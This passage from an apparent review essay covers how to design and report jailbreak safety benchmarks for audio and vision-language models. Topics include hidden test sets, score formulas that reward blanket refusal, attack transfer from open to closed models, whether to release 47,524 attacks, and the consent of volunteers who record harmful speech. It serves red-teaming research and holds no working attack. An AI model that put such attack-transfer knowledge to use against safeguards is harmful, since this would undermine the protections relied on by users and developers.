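Developers will train on whatever a benchmark's makers publish, so part of the test must stay hidden. Anyone testing an attack should tune it on a public set of requests and then run it once on the hidden set. Defences also need a round of testing against adaptive attacks.

The choice of attacks also affects whether a benchmark is fair. For AJailBench, text jailbreaks were kept only if they had already got past ChatGPT's filters. This kept the test difficult, but choosing attacks that worked against one company's models can make those models look worse than their competitors.

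Confidence intervals have to account for recordings that resemble each other. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of the harmless recordings in AOR-Bench, which matches 244 out of 500. If those 500 were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. But they share 50 background scenes, and if the model always reacted the same way to a given scene, the margin would be 14 points. The actual margin is probably in between, and testers can estimate it by resampling whole scenes instead of single recordings. Several versions of one request should also be resampled as a group.

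### One score or a profile

Buyers and regulators have good reason to want a single score, defined in advance, that they can compare across models. It prevents a developer with 40 results from advertising only the best one.

Omni-SafetyBench illustrates the cost of combining results. Its safety score is

$$\frac{(1-a)(1+0.5\,r)}{1.5}$$

where $a$ is the share of understood requests that drew a harmful answer and $r$ is the share that the model refused. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect 1. One that answers every request harmlessly, perhaps by explaining the danger, gets 0.67. The benchmark has no harmless requests on which the first model could lose points.

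A second score measures how consistent a model's safety is across the 24 forms. Unified-IO2 has the best consistency of the 11 models, at 0.83, but the worst safety, at 0.30. It is consistent because it does badly on all the forms, so a high consistency score can be misleading by itself.

Combined scores can also make mistakes hard to notice. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro are both reported to have an average safety score of 0.78, but when requests combined sound, pictures and text, Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers 27.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 11.3%. Applying the formula to the published rates gives about 0.69 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No matter how the published rates are distributed over the 24 forms, Gemini 3 Pro's score could not exceed 0.74, so at least some of the figures must be wrong.

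The better compromise is to report one headline result per track, at an attack budget chosen in advance, and to publish the full curves and the separate rates for each attack type alongside it. This limits developers' freedom to pick favourable numbers while still treating a bystander and a lone persistent user as different threats.

### Open models as evidence about closed ones

Gradient attacks on open models show most clearly how badly safeguards can fail. Closed models may have similar designs or even share an encoder with an open one, so their developers would be unwise to ignore a 90% success rate against a closely related open model. Anyone who stole a closed model's weights could also run the same attack on it directly.

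Perturbations seldom transfer between models, so a high white-box success rate on an open model is good evidence that this type of attack is possible, but not of how often it would work on a closed model.

Testing directly whether attacks transfer is more informative. Gallivanone and colleagues built attacks on six open vision-language models and tried them on six closed ones, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. They built more of the attacks on the open models whose attacks had transferred best in early tests. This is sensible for finding failures, but the success rates will overstate how often a typical attack transfers. Developers could settle the question for their own models by running the benchmark's full-access track internally and publishing the results, without revealing anything about the weights.

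### Whether to release the attacks

Gallivanone and colleagues say they released all 47,524 of their attacks because generating them is expensive. Small research groups can use the released attacks to test models and train defences without repeating the work. Evaluation is expensive too: Cheng and colleagues used about 9,216 GPU hours and spent $1,000 querying GPT-4o-Audio. Public data also helps people find errors. Researchers found several of the inconsistencies in this literature only because others had published detailed results.

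The case against releasing test items is stronger for compositional attacks than for perturbations, because anyone can play a dialogue that works on a commercial assistant, while a perturbation tuned to an old open model is of little use to most people. Public items also lose their value as a test once developers train on them.

A public practice set and a hidden test set would preserve most of the benefits. RedVox offers some evidence that a partial release can still rank models properly. About half of its data is available, and the models' ranking on that half has a correlation of 0.98 with their ranking on the full data. With eight models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking would produce that correlation. The agreement is partly automatic because the full data include the released half. Comparing the rankings on two random halves would be a harder test.

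### Fixed sets or live attackers

A fixed set of attacks takes few resources to run and tests every model on the same ones, so it is the right tool for tracking progress from one version of a model to the next. It becomes less useful as it ages, because developers may have trained their models on last year's recordings. A model may then resist those recordings but still fail against slightly changed versions of the same attacks.

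Live attackers adapt, as real ones do. But their success depends on their skill and how long they have, and they improve with practice, so the last model they attack may look the most vulnerable. Organisers can reduce these effects by giving every team the same number of hours per model and assigning the models in random order, but the results will still depend on which teams took part. Live testing is therefore better suited to checking claims that a system is secure than to comparing systems, which fixed attack sets do better.

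### The people who record harmful speech

Recording realistic speech for a benchmark burdens people in ways that writing text doesn't. Savoldi and colleagues surveyed the volunteers who recorded harmful requests for RedVox. Most were comfortable writing such requests and releasing the text, but 61.5% were uncomfortable releasing recordings of themselves saying them. More than half (56.4%) said that speaking the words made them feel more responsible for the content than writing them, and another 23.1% said it probably did. Many feared that somebody might recognise their voice and associate them with the material. Some had trouble finding a private place to record.

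These were researchers who worked on speech or AI safety and believed in the project. People hired for the job might find it harder to refuse. The RedVox team limited the number of requests per person, let volunteers skip any of them, and asked separately for consent to take part and consent to release the recordings. Half of the volunteers declined to release theirs. Peng and colleagues promised their six speakers that they would never publish the speakers' recordings.

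Synthetic speech seems, on average, to be a good substitute for human recordings. In JALMBench, plain requests succeeded 21.5% of the time when recorded by people and 22.1% of the time in the standard synthetic voice. That comparison involved six speakers, a subset of the requests and no attacks, so it doesn't establish that synthetic voices can replace human recordings in every test. It suggests that a benchmark could use synthetic voices for most items and check a small sample against real speech.

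Nearly half of the RedVox volunteers wanted technology that disguises their voices. This would protect them, but it might also remove the accent or emotion that makes human recordings useful. Savoldi and colleagues suggest a platform where developers submit a model and get back its scores, so that the recordings never leave the server, but they had no long-term funding to run one.

Compositional attacks in the first sense avoid part of the problem, because nobody has to say anything harmful. A volunteer can read an innocent question, and the benchmark's makers can add the sound that changes its meaning. They should still tell the volunteer beforehand what the finished recording will contain.
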